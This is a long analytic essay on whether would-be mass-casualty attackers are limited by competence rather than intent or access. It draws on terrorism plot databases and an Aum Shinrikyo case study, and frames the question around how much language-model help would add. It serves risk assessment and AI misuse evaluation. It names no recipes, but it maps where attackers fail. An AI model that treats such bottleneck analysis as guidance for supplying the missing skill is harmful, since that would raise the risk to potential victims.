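# Which Attackers Are Held Back by Competence Rather Than Intent or Access

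## Intent, access and competence, and how to tell which one is the limit

An attack meant to kill many people requires someone to want it, get the materials, make the plan work and avoid arrest until it is done. Terrorism researchers have long studied these conditions separately, because a government that knows which one an attacker lacks has a better idea of what to guard. AI language models have made the distinction more important, because they can explain, plan and correct mistakes but cannot supply restricted materials. How much such help adds to the danger depends largely on how many would-be killers have the will and the materials and lack only the skill.

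### Four conditions for a successful attack

The older literature usually uses two conditions. Cragin and Daly (2004), in a RAND study for the US Air Force, rated armed groups on their motivation to attack the United States and their capability to do it. The Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka were highly capable but had little hostility toward Americans. Jemaah Islamiya, an Islamist group in Southeast Asia, had shown its willingness to attack US citizens overseas but could not mount large operations.

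Capability in this sense combines things that AI would affect very differently. Cragin and Daly count weapons, money and training among a group's operational tools. A chatbot might replace some training, but it can't supply weapons, so training and weapons need to go under separate names.

Intent is the settled will to carry out an attack of a given kind and scale. The US Department of Homeland Security's glossary of risk terms (DHS 2010) likewise ties an adversary's intent to a type of attack or target, so a man who intends to stab strangers does not necessarily intend to poison a city. Access is the ability to obtain the materials, weapons, money, premises or targets an attack needs. Competence is the ability to carry out the plan with the materials in hand, including technical skill, planning and organisation. The remaining condition is that the attacker goes undetected, meaning that no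 police force, intelligence service or bystander steps in before the attack is complete.

Competence is specific to a task. RAND's *Understanding Why Terrorist Operations Succeed or Fail* attributes an operation's outcome to how well the group's capabilities and resources match the operation's requirements and the security measures it faces. A cell that is skilled with rifles may not know how to handle a pathogen. A novice here means a person without training in the specific skill an attack requires, so a novice may hold a doctorate in another field.

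### Successes as a product of chances

A simple product ties the conditions together:

successes = number of plotters × chance of access × chance of competent execution × chance of going undetected

The number of plotters represents intent because it counts only people who have decided to carry out the attack. DHS similarly splits the likelihood of a successful attack into the likelihood that someone attempts it and the likelihood that the attempt succeeds. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) adds severity, because successful attacks can differ enormously in how many people they kill.

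Each chance in the product assumes that the earlier conditions hold, so the chance of competent execution is the chance that a plotter who already has the materials can use them. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) applied this rule in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, where experts graded chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attack plans by non-experts. The technical graders judged each stage as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, while a separate panel estimated how likely the security forces were to intervene.

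The numbers below are invented and describe three imaginary classes of 1,000 plotters each. The last three columns each give how many plotters would succeed if one chance rose to 100% and the others stayed the same.

| Imaginary class | Access | Competence | Undetected | Successes | Perfect access | Perfect competence | Perfect concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, with fair access | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 20 | 40 | 200 | 50 |
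| Skilled and well supplied | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 324 | 360 | 360 | 810 |
| Unskilled, almost no access | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 | 4 | 1 |

The unskilled plotters with fair access succeed 20 times (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4). Perfect access would double that, and perfect competence would multiply it by ten. The skilled and well-supplied plotters succeed 324 times, and perfect competence would add only 36. Raising any chance p to 1 multiplies successes by 1/p, so raising the smallest chance in the row adds the most successes.

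That obstacle is the binding constraint, the one whose removal would most increase an attacker's chance of success. The term is familiar from economics, where *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) urges governments to start with whatever most holds back growth instead of working through long lists of reforms. It warns against confusing a large distortion with a binding one. For example, abolishing a heavy tax on foreign borrowing will do almost nothing for a country that lacks demand for investment. Similarly, attackers can be unskilled without competence being their limit. The plotters in the bottom row of the table are exactly as unskilled as those in the top row, but perfect skill would raise their successes only from 0.4 to 4, because hardly any of them can get the materials.

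Nobody gains perfect competence from a chatbot, and the effect of smaller gains is less clear-cut. Suppose AI help adds ten percentage points of competence to everyone. The unskilled plotters with fair access go from 20 successful attacks to 40. The skilled and well-supplied ones go from 324 to 360, which is a far smaller proportional increase but adds more attacks, since nearly all of them have something to use the extra skill on. These results depend heavily on the size of each class. If the skilled and well-supplied class held 50 people instead of 1,000, the same help would add fewer than two attacks.

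### Tacit knowledge and uplift

Much of competence is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice or from a teacher and that is hard to convey in writing. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, applied this idea to Islamist militants, distinguishing *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge found in manuals, from *mētis*, the practical sense that comes from experience. Kenney argued that the internet spread plenty of *techne* but little *mētis*, which made it a poor substitute for a training camp.

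It is disputed whether that still holds when people can put their questions to an AI model. *Uplift* is the usual term for how much more a person can do with AI help than with other available sources. A model that recites a textbook passage gives its user information but no uplift if the user could have found the textbook. For this reason, Gupta and colleagues compared their AI-assisted planners with others who had an ordinary search engine. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, which shows in written plans, from "real uplift", which shows when an unskilled person can competently do a complex task at the bench. Only real uplift directly measures competence as defined above.

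Models may be good at the part of tacit knowledge that is merely unwritten. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), a study unrelated to weapons, reports that models can learn from experts' decisions and restate the pattern as steps for novices. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test on biological threats, with answers meant to be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. Every model tested beat 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, though none reached the experts' consensus score of 80%. Those models date from mid-2025, and stronger ones have since been released. But a multiple-choice test can only measure knowledge that can be put into words, which leaves out steady hands and the habit of noticing that something looks wrong. *Artificial intelligence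 and biosecurity* (2026), a review, treats tacit knowledge as a significant barrier for non-experts but also reports an analysis that calls the barrier overstated.

### The test for a competence limit

Most terrorist attempts are unsuccessful, according to Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016), but the reason matters. In a foiled plot, police, intelligence services or bystanders stop the attackers. A failed plot goes wrong because the attackers make a mistake or their means don't work.

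An attack needs intent, access and competence, so competence was the limit if an attacker tried, had the materials, and still failed without anyone interfering. Trying shows intent, having the materials shows access, and the lack of interference rules out detection as the cause of failure.

Homeland Security Institute's *Underlying Reasons for Success and Failure of Terrorist Attacks* (2007) examines eight attacks and plots against railways and aircraft, including three British cases that illustrate the test. On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's transport network. Two weeks later, another group carried bombs onto the same network, but the devices did not explode as intended and nobody died. This second attack passes the test. In August 2006, police arrested a group planning to blow up airliners before any of its members had boarded one. That plot does not pass,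 even if the bombs would have been duds, because the arrests prevented an attempt that could be observed.

The test undercounts competence limits because some of the plotters whom police arrest would have failed anyway, and clumsy plotters may well be the easiest to catch. A single failure can also mislead, because bad luck looks just like lack of skill. Attackers with a 0.9 chance of competent execution still fail one time in ten. Repeated failure, by one attacker or by several similar ones, is much better evidence. Failure also depends on what the attacker wanted, so an attack that kills people can still be evidence of a competence limit. For example, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo killed far fewer people in its 1995 nerve-agent attack on the Tokyo subway than its resources might have allowed.

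A case that passes the test does not show whether AI could have supplied what was missing, which might have been a fact, practical skill or a colleague who kept to the schedule. The public evidence is often insufficient to tell. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that key evidence on malicious actors' technical bottlenecks in biological weapons remains confidential.

### Where the conditions run together

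Multiplying the factors assumes that each can change without affecting the others. Hausmann and colleagues faced the same difficulty in economics, where loosening one constraint can ease or worsen others. They advised relying on the direct effect because the interactions are hard to estimate. With attackers, some interactions between the factors are too strong to leave out.

Difficulty keeps some people who would like to attack from ever becoming plotters, so what looks like a lack of intent is partly a lack of skill. DHS counts anything that lowers an adversary's confidence of success as a deterrent, and a method that looks impossibly hard does this without anyone arranging it. If the unskilled plotters with fair access in the earlier example doubled their competence to 0.2, successes would rise from 20 to 40. If the better odds also drew in 500 more plotters, successes would rise to 60.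 Kempkey and colleagues expect AI-assisted planning to raise both attempts and success rates, though they claim confidence only in the direction of the change. But they also point out that groups that depend on a local population for recruits and money have reasons to avoid indiscriminate slaughter, and those reasons would remain however skilled the groups became.

Attackers also respond to obstacles by changing their timing, target, resources or method, which DHS calls threat shifting. Someone who finds a chemical plot too hard may use a knife or a car instead, and the incident is then recorded as a simple attack that worked. Investigators learn of the abandoned plan only if they find notes, purchases or a confession. Good AI help could keep an attacker on the more destructive plan, but encouraging and inadequate help could keep him on a plan that fails when he would otherwise have switched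 to an easier one and killed someone.

Skill helps with the other conditions too, because a capable plotter is better at finding suppliers and at not alarming them. If perfect competence also raised the unskilled plotters' access from 0.5 to 0.6 and their chance of going undetected from 0.4 to 0.5, they would succeed 300 times rather than the 200 in the table. But concealment can reduce competence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found in *Barriers to bioweapons* that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge inside covert weapons programmes, and a plotter who tells nobody has no one to consult. Kempkey and colleagues see AI easing this trade-off because it offers someone working alone flexible guidance similar to a human adviser's, although a chatbot conversation can itself leave evidence.

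Where these limits overlap, the test counts a plotter who never obtains the material as an access failure, even if a more competent one would have obtained it. This is another reason to treat the number of proven competence failures as a minimum.

### Classes of attacker

An actor class is a group of potential attackers alike in skill, resources and organisation. Six are enough to sort the known cases.

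- The untrained lone actor plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group, and has no relevant technical education. Some studies count very small cells as lone actors as well.
- The technically educated lone actor has studied or worked in a related science or trade, without necessarily having done the specific thing the attack requires.
- The skilled insider has both the expertise and the access, usually through a job.
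- A small cell is a handful of people with little money who can divide the work and check one another's mistakes. Every extra member is also someone who may talk.
- A well-funded group can buy equipment, rent premises and pay staff, but has to hide from the state it operates in.
- An armed organisation holding territory has space and time to practise with less fear of arrest. It can also lend its skill to outsiders through a remote coach, a member who instructs an attacker elsewhere through online messages.

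Ranking physical attackers on a single scale from weak to strong hides the people who matter most here, those who are strong in one respect and weak in another. A rich group without scientists might rank the same as a scientist without money, though AI help would affect them very differently. A single scale would be simpler, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses one for cyberattackers, with five tiers running from low-skill, high-volume attackers to operators on the level of nation-states.

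For most weapon types, Gupta and colleagues recruited people with at least one relevant college-level course but no completed degree in the field. They argue that someone with no technical education cannot turn a model's instructions into action and meets further barriers at every later stage. They excluded experts, reasoning that experts could already plan or carry out such attacks. That is a sound reason for a study of whom AI newly enables, but it does not show that experts gain nothing. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. In cybercrime, where modellers have compared attackers at several skill levels, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that AI did not consistently help either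 weaker or stronger attackers more across nine scenarios.

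## What databases of attacks and plots show about failure

Several research groups have recorded how terrorist plots end, and their counts come closest to measuring the chances described above. Most of these groups were studying policing or radicalisation rather than skill. Brookings observes that success and failure in terrorism are often hard to tell apart, and each group distinguished them differently.

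### What the datasets count

The Global Terrorism Database, a standard source of attack statistics, leaves out foiled plots. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) reports that it also lacks information on the attackers and their preparations. The database counts an attack as successful if the attackers used their weapon, whatever the result. A bomb that explodes in an empty street is a success by this standard even if the bomber hoped to kill hundreds, so the database obscures much of the failure that matters here.

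*Plots, attacks, and the measurement of terrorism* (Hegghammer and Ketchley, 2023) uses the term "plot attrition" for the loss of plots before execution. Its study of jihadism in Europe found that common ways of predicting terrorism can give different results depending on whether researchers count plots or attacks. Adjusting for the strength of a state's security services did not solve the problem. *Introducing the Jihadi Plots in Europe Dataset (JPED)* (Nesser, 2024) describes a dataset, developed over nearly two decades, that includes foiled plots because launched attacks alone may misrepresent the scale and nature of the threat.

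START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, collected 121 jihadist plots against the United States and 314 against allied countries from 1993 to 2017. START's *Comparing Failed, Foiled, Completed and Successful Terrorist Attacks* defines the allies as members of the European Union and NATO, plus Australia and New Zealand. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) defines a completed plot as one in which the attackers carried out every step, whether or not the attack had the physical effect they wanted. A successful plot achieved the planned physical action, regardless of how many people died. The paper uses "failed" and "foiled" in roughly the senses given earlier, but one plot can have several of these labels, since an attacker might set off one bomb and police might seize another.

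Jensen and colleagues built PIRUS-Plots, which covers 1,433 ideologically motivated crimes in the United States from 1990 to 2021. It includes only people who radicalised in the country, which excludes the attacks of 11 September 2001, and only plotters who took at least one practical step, such as trying to get a weapon. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Ellis, Pantucci and colleagues, 2016) identifies 98 plots in thirty European countries between 2000 and 2014. It counts individuals and groups of up to three as lone actors if they worked without outside direction or direct support, and it records whether each plot led to a launched attack.

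The label "failed" comes closest to a lack of competence, but START and Jensen et al. also use it for plotters who changed their minds, which is a loss of intent.

### How often plotters achieve what they want

Jensen and colleagues excluded 232 financial crimes and sorted the other 1,201 events by outcome. About half were foiled plots and just over 8% were failures. In the remaining 42.8%, the attackers used their weapon, though they achieved their immediate aim in only about 30% of all events. Outcomes vary greatly with the kind of plot.

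| Kind of plot | Foiled | Failed | Weapon used | Aim achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property crime | 14.4% | 9.1% | 76.5% | 76.1% |
| Attack on fewer than four people | 41.4% | 7.0% | 51.6% | 46.1% |
| Attack on four or more people | 63.8% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 9.1% |

The last column is a subset of the one before it. For attacks on four or more people, achieving the aim means killing or injuring at least four.

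The percentages in this table include plots that police or bystanders stopped, which makes failure look rare and about equally common in every row. Of every 100 plots to attack four or more people, about 36 escaped interference. The attackers used a weapon in 28 of those 36 and reached four casualties in only nine, or about one in four. Among smaller attacks that nobody stopped, nearly four in five succeeded, as did nine in ten property crimes.

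Most of the shortfall arises after the attacker has used the weapon, and lack of skill is only one possible reason, since victims also run or fight back and police arrive. The researchers also sometimes had to infer from the target and weapon that an attacker wanted at least four victims. But four casualties is a low threshold, since injuries count. I take the gap as the best statistical sign that hurting many people is much harder than launching an attack.

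The American plots recorded by START had even fewer successes. Of the 121 plots, 15 succeeded completely and ten in part, while 82% were wholly or partly foiled. The plotters' own mistakes or changes of mind played a role in 16 plots, but only six of these failed completely and without outside intervention.

### Guns, knives and bombs

Weapon choice makes a large difference to whether a plot leads to an attack and how many people die. In the European data of Ellis and colleagues, every identified firearms plot led to a launched attack, as did 92% of plots with bladed weapons and 45% of those with explosives. Firearms attacks killed 6.65 people on average, explosives 0.57 and blades 0.36. The firearms average is high largely because of Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, most of them by shooting. All the other attacks in the database killed 118 people in total.

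The launch rates are weak evidence about skill. Ellis and colleagues point out that making or buying explosives gives police more chances to intervene, so the 45% for explosives reflects access and detection as well as competence. The 100% rate for firearms is probably too high, because someone who owns a gun and quietly gives up leaves little for a researcher to find. The death rates are more informative. A working bomb in a crowd can kill far more people than a knife, yet the bombers in this database killed hardly more people per attack than the stabbers.

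American data show the same pattern. Jensen and colleagues class bombings and assassinations as difficult plots and estimate that their odds of success were 82% lower than those of other plots, after controlling for the target, the attackers and police involvement. START found more bombings among the foiled plots and more armed assaults among the successful ones.

Changes over time suggest that attackers adapt. In PIRUS-Plots, failures made up 5.1% of events in the 1990s, 16.2% in the following decade and 5.8% from 2011 to 2021. Between the last two periods, the share of events involving explosives fell from nearly half to 31.5%, while plots with firearms nearly doubled and became the majority. This looks like the threat shifting described earlier. Attackers can fail less often by choosing easier weapons, without becoming more skilled. The overall mix of plots also changed, so weapons may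 not explain the whole drop in failures.

*Analysis of Jihadi Terrorism Incidents in Western Europe, 2001–2010* (Jordan, 2012) covers 85 incidents, about two-thirds of which involved explosives. Police disrupted 63 of them before the attackers could act. Of the remaining 22, Jordan classes 19 as failed and three as executed: the Madrid train bombings, the murder of the Dutch film director Theo van Gogh and the London bombings of July 2005. Plotters who tried to attack or were about to therefore failed 86% of the time.

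This is a rate for plots, and a failure rate for bombs would have to count each device separately. The plot datasets described here do not cover Iraq or Afghanistan, so they cannot be used to compare Western bombers with those in war zones. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, because bomb-makers in a war zone may have military munitions as well as time to practise and experienced colleagues. Their results would reflect better access as well as greater competence. Jordan notes that homemade bombs killed many people in London, Bali, Casablanca and Jakarta, so some groups could make them work outside a war zone, although most of the European plotters who tried could not.

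### Lone attackers, pairs and groups

Frequently repeated figures suggest that people who act alone are the least effective. *Differences between lone, pair and group terror attackers analysed in study* (Jacques, 2024) reported that 30% of lone attackers completed their plans, compared with 40% of those in pairs and 41% of those in groups. The figures come from *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024), which covered 143 people sentenced for extremist offences between 1983 and 2021. Of these, 44 had acted alone, 20 in pairs and 79 in groups.

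These percentages count convicted people rather than plots. Five members of one cell count five times, and attackers who died, such as the four London suicide bombers, are left out. Leaving them out probably lowers the completion rate for groups that carried out suicide attacks. The difference between lone attackers and groups is also small for a sample of this size. Thirty per cent of 44 is about 13 people, and four or five more completed attacks would have brought lone attackers level with groups. Police and security services stopped most plots in all three categories, so the percentages mostly reflect who got caught.

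Results for lone attackers vary across other datasets. In the European database, 60 of 79 individuals launched their attacks, compared with six of 12 pairs and six of seven trios. START found that 63.2% of American jihadists who acted, or may have acted, entirely alone had at least some success, a higher rate than teams had. But none of the 15 lone-attacker incidents in Jordan's data succeeded.

Jordan's figures help to explain the disagreement because they separate arrest from failure. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of incidents.

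| Attackers | Incidents | Disrupted | Failed | Executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells linked to an armed organisation | 41 | 34 | 5 | 2 |
| Independent cells | 29 | 23 | 5 | 1 |
| People acting alone | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Police disrupted 40% of plots by people acting alone, compared with about 80% of those by cells. But lone attackers failed every time they tried to attack, while linked cells succeeded in two of seven attempts. Jordan attributes this to the lone attackers' lack of professionalism and expert support.

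The numbers are tiny, and one man, Domenico Quaranta, accounts for four of the nine failures. Jordan also applies a strict standard, counting the 2010 stabbing of a British member of parliament as a failure because the victim survived. Still, Quaranta's four failures suggest that he was limited by competence.

The contrast with the United States is probably due largely to differences in weapons. A second person adds little to a shooting, but can supply missing skills and catch mistakes when a plan has many technical steps. If that is right, working alone limits competence mainly in attacks with more complex weapons.

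Jensen and colleagues tested the effect of acting alone while controlling for other differences, but their estimate was too imprecise to show whether it helped or hurt. They did find that each additional connection to other extremists raised the odds of success by 26%. They had expected connections to help by spreading knowledge and tactical expertise, but connections can also provide weapons, money and encouragement, so this result does not isolate the effect of skill.

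### What an experienced fighter adds

If competence limits attackers, plots that include a trained or experienced person should do better. The best-known estimate comes from Hegghammer's *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, a 2013 article on jihadists from North America, Western Europe and Australia. Hegghammer compiled 106 plots to attack Western countries between 1990 and 2010 and identified 401 core plotters. He found evidence in public sources that at least 107 of them had previously trained or fought abroad, and 49 of the plots included one or more of these veterans.

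| Plots | Total | Executed | Killed someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a veteran | 49 | 14 (29%) | 8 (16%) |
| Without a veteran | 57 | 10 (18%) | 4 (7%) |

Plots involving a veteran were therefore about one and a half times as likely to be carried out, and about twice as likely to kill someone. Hegghammer also cites Marc Sageman's study of 60 plots, in which a veteran's presence doubled the probability that a plot was carried out.

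The doubling in lethality is based on 12 fatal attacks, and neither difference in the table is statistically significant. Much of the gap also arises before any attack takes place. Among executed plots, eight of 14 with veterans killed someone, compared with four of ten without, so those with veterans were only about 1.4 times as likely to be fatal. Veterans might get further because they are better at avoiding arrest, which is a different skill from making a weapon work.

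Hegghammer warns that past fighting is probably under-reported, especially in poorly documented plots. Journalists and courts usually investigate deadly attacks more thoroughly than failed plots, so they are more likely to discover that a successful attacker had fought abroad. This would exaggerate the effect of experience.

Even a reliable difference would not show that experience caused it. People who travel to a war may already be more committed than those who stay at home. Armed organisations then choose whom to send back, and presumably prefer the capable ones. Hegghammer describes recruits who intended to join a foreign insurgency but, once in a training camp, agreed to attack the West out of loyalty, because of peer pressure or because they had no way out. Such a recruit returns with new skills, but also with stronger motives and possibly with money and instructions, and Hegghammer's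 data cannot separate the effects of these.

A fairer comparison would use people who wanted to fight abroad but could not get there, since their initial commitment was similar to that of the people who went. At least 13 of the 294 plotters without foreign experience had expressed that wish, which is too few for a useful estimate. The comparison would also not correct for the organisation's later choice of whom to send back.

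Other results are mixed. *How dangerous are Domestic Terror Plotters with Foreign Fighter Experience?* finds that, in the American cases from Hegghammer's own dataset, having a returnee involved made an executed plot less likely to cause mass casualties. Jensen and colleagues found no significant effect of either military experience or training for the plot on whether it succeeded, but their estimate for training is imprecise. Its published standard error is compatible with anything from a two-thirds reduction in the odds of success to nearly a doubling.

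Ellis and colleagues found that European lone actors with military training or experience killed an average of 2.29 people each, compared with 1.47 for the others. Leaving out Breivik, who had no military training, lowers the second figure to 0.68. The authorities prevented 18% of attacks planned by people with a military background and 36% of those planned by people without one. Ellis and colleagues suggest that military experience may have helped plotters avoid detection, but acknowledge that they cannot establish cause.

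Experience probably helps, but the size of the effect is unknown and seems to depend on the attack. Military training is useful for shooting people but may be irrelevant to making a chemical weapon. A veteran also brings practised skill and personal authority, so the doubling in Hegghammer's data is a poor guide to what written advice alone would add.

### Plots that end before skill is tested

Most plotters never reach the point at which their skill would matter. START could determine how far 114 of the American plots it studied had progressed, and 72 of those ended before the attackers began to carry them out. Of the 42 that reached that stage, 12 had been known to the authorities since the plotters first communicated their intent. In most of those 12, undercover officers supplied weapons that could not work and waited for the suspect to use or collect them. The plotters in the other 30,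 about a quarter of the 114, reached the final stage without being discovered earlier.

A sting of this kind is evidence of intent but provides almost no evidence about the other conditions. The police supply the suspect with a harmless device, so nobody learns whether he could have made or bought a real one. Some of these plots might never have existed without the sting. Hegghammer notes that informants took part in more than a third of American terrorism investigations in the 2000s. He describes two men who wanted to fight abroad until FBI informants drew them into plots at home. In PIRUS-Plots, informants were present in nearly 40% of cases from 2011 to 2021. Counting every such case as an independent plot overstates how many people would have killed if the police had not stopped them.

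The calculation above for American mass-casualty plots ignores the foiled plots and measures competence among the rest. This works only if the people who get caught are as skilled as those who do not. Gruenewald, Klein and colleagues (2016) compared jihadist homicides in the United States with unsuccessful plots between 1990 and 2014, and found that both the plotters and their intended crimes differed.

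Studying only the plotters whom police fail to catch can greatly overestimate how capable plotters are. Suppose that 50 of 100 plotters are skilled and each have a 90% chance of executing an attack competently, while the other 50 are unskilled and each have a 20% chance. The average is 55%. If police catch 40% of the skilled plotters and 80% of the unskilled ones, 30 skilled and 10 unskilled plotters remain. On average, 29 of those 40, or 73%, would execute their attacks competently.

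The bias can also run the other way. Jordan's linked cells had the best record once they attacked, but police disrupted their plots twice as often as those of people acting alone. Wherever police concentrate on the most capable groups, those who manage to attack will be less skilled than plotters in general.

The American figures at least set limits on the share of plots that would fail without intervention. In 8.3% of mass-casualty plots, the attackers failed to use a weapon even though no one stopped them. If every foiled plot would otherwise have reached that stage, the failure rate is 8.3%. If none would have, it is 72.1%. If the test is four casualties instead of weapon use, the range is 27.1% to 90.9%. Better statistics on the attacks that took place would not narrow these ranges, because the uncertainty is about what the foiled plotters would have done.

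All these figures leave out plans that people abandoned without attracting attention. PIRUS-Plots could not include someone who bought materials, could not make them work and gave up, unless an arrest or charge followed. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that abandoned plots are often missing from public sources. Hegghammer thinks that governments conceal few foiled plots, since publicity makes them look competent and may deter others, but this good argument applies only to plots the police discovered. Some of the people who gave up unnoticed were held back by a lack of competence, so their absence makes skill look less important than it is.

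A database could also easily record a failure of skill as a foiled plot when the plotter's own error led to the arrest. Ellis and colleagues report that chance led to the discovery of 40% of the right-wing lone actors whom the authorities identified before an attack, including one who accidentally set off a device.

The strongest finding about access has a similar weakness. In the analysis by Jensen and colleagues, plotters who had acquired a weapon had almost ten times the odds of success of those who had not. This doesn't show that access matters more than training, because plotters must have a weapon before they can use it. Early arrests also prevent people from acquiring one, so the estimate partly measures how long a plotter stayed free.

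In these databases, plotters achieve mass casualties less often than smaller aims, and bomb attacks fail more often than gun attacks. But an attack marked "failed" may have failed because the attacker lost his nerve, never understood the weapon, or was competent but unlucky. Telling these apart requires the history of the case. This is especially true of chemical and biological attacks, which have been attempted too rarely for failure rates to mean much.

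## Aum Shinrikyo, 1990 to 1995

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, made the best-documented attempt by any private group to kill on a large scale with chemical and biological weapons. It ran a programme for each between 1990 and 1995. The biological weapons harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows, while the chemical weapons killed about 20 people and made thousands ill. Because one leader ordered both programmes and the same funds paid for them, comparing them reveals more about competence than studying either alone.

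### Money, recruits and legal protection

The sect began in the mid-1980s as a Tokyo yoga studio run by Chizuo Matsumoto, a partly blind acupuncturist who later called himself Shoko Asahara. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Asahara first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about.

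New members signed over their property to the sect, in some cases including companies. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, points out that the sect also owed much to conditions in Japan. The country exempted recognised religions from tax, and its authorities were reluctant to interfere with them because of the religious persecution before 1945. The sect recruited promising young scientists from leading institutes, where it found people receptive to mysticism.

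When a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual in 1988, the sect's leaders hid the death, partly to protect its legal status as a registered religion, according to an article in Fair Observer. They then killed a member who said he would tell the police. Later in 1989 they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and infant son. About a dozen people in the inner circle committed most of the sect's crimes themselves. Bleek suggests that each crime made the next one easier and made it harder for any of them to leave.

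In 1990 Asahara's followers stood for parliament. The sect spent millions of dollars on the campaign and won very few votes. According to Bleek, this defeat apparently triggered the sect's decision to start the apocalypse rather than wait for it. Reader, a scholar of religion, also thinks that the sect's failure to win the following its leader wanted was a significant factor in its turn to violence.

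### The biological programme

The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* dates the sect's first biological laboratories and first attack to March and April 1990. Members tried to spread botulinum toxin near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, and the police noticed nothing. The sect already had reason to doubt its product, because animal tests had shown no effect. One member fell into a vat of the supposed toxin, nearly drowned, and showed no sign of poisoning.

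That autumn, police arrested three of the sect's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police did not know that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant there. The sect assumed that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It started again in 1992, this time with anthrax, and in 1993 made several releases in Tokyo. Residents near one of its buildings complained of a foul smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The sect also returned to botulinum toxin in 1993, using it against individuals and a subway station, again without harming anyone.

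The biological programme largely meets the criteria for being limited by competence. The sect clearly had the intent, since it returned to these weapons after each failure. Nobody interfered with the releases. The arrests of 1990 interrupted the work, but the first attacks had already failed by then.

Aum lacked competence, although on a strict reading its failure was one of access. It had ample money and premises, but it avoided ordinary scientific suppliers for fear that investigators could trace an order, and Bleek thinks it probably never possessed a harmful agent. A competent group would have recognised that the material was harmless, but Aum kept releasing it. Judging whether a product works is part of being able to carry out the plan.

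Bleek also calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that there were several obstacles and any one of them might have been enough to cause it. Outside help with one obstacle might therefore have left the sect likely to fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the work had four stages and the sect had a one-in-ten chance of managing each. Its chance of success would be one in 10,000. An adviser who made one stage certain would raise that only to one in 1,000.

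### The chemical programme and the two attacks

The sect pursued both chemical and biological weapons, and came to rely on chemical ones as its biological work failed. Access was easier for chemical weapons because the sect could buy what it needed on the open market. Most of its attempts to assassinate individuals with chemical agents still failed. In an attempt on the leader of a rival religious group, the attackers contaminated themselves.

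On 27 June 1994, members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto. They were targeting three judges they expected to rule against the sect in a land dispute. The judges survived, but people living nearby died. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on several trains in the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. According to Zanders, they were trying to distract the police, who were about to raid the sect.

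Counts of the dead differ slightly. For Matsumoto, Zanders gives seven deaths and 600 injured, while later counts give eight deaths because they include a victim who died in 2008. For Tokyo, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths, Zanders gives 13, and some recent counts give 14. Estimates of the injured in Tokyo range from about 1,000 to more than 6,000, probably in large part because sources define an injury differently. The Council's figure of 6,000 covers everyone who sought medical attention.

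The chemical programme does not pass the simple form of the test, because the weapon worked well enough to kill. It still fell far short of Asahara's goal of toppling the government and ruling Japan. The Tokyo attack also failed in its immediate aim of preventing police raids, and within two days police were raiding the sect's premises across the country. A month later, men with nothing like Aum's wealth or scientific staff killed 168 people with a truck bomb in Oklahoma City, many times the number Aum killed in Tokyo.

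Some of the shortfall was plainly due to a lack of skill. Zanders attributes the judges' survival to a series of errors by the attackers. The people who developed the weapons also carried out the attacks, and they had no experience of planning operations. But Aum carried out the Tokyo attack under the threat of a police raid, so haste may explain part of the shortfall there. That part should be attributed to detection rather than lack of skill, even though the police stopped nobody on the day.

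### What the members' testimony is worth

Much of what outsiders know about the inside of the two programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the project, which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the sect. Bleek, who worked on the project's early stages, writes that apparently nobody had previously questioned the key members in detail about the biological programme. Japanese investigators had been more interested in the weapons that killed people.

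The interviews began in 2008. Prison visits lasted an hour at most, the authorities allowed no recordings, and only two members of the team spoke Japanese. The team never interviewed Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme. Another important witness, Hideo Murai, through whom Asahara had sometimes issued orders, was already dead. *A Pivotal Year*, a journalist's account of the case, reports that an assassin killed him during the criminal investigation.

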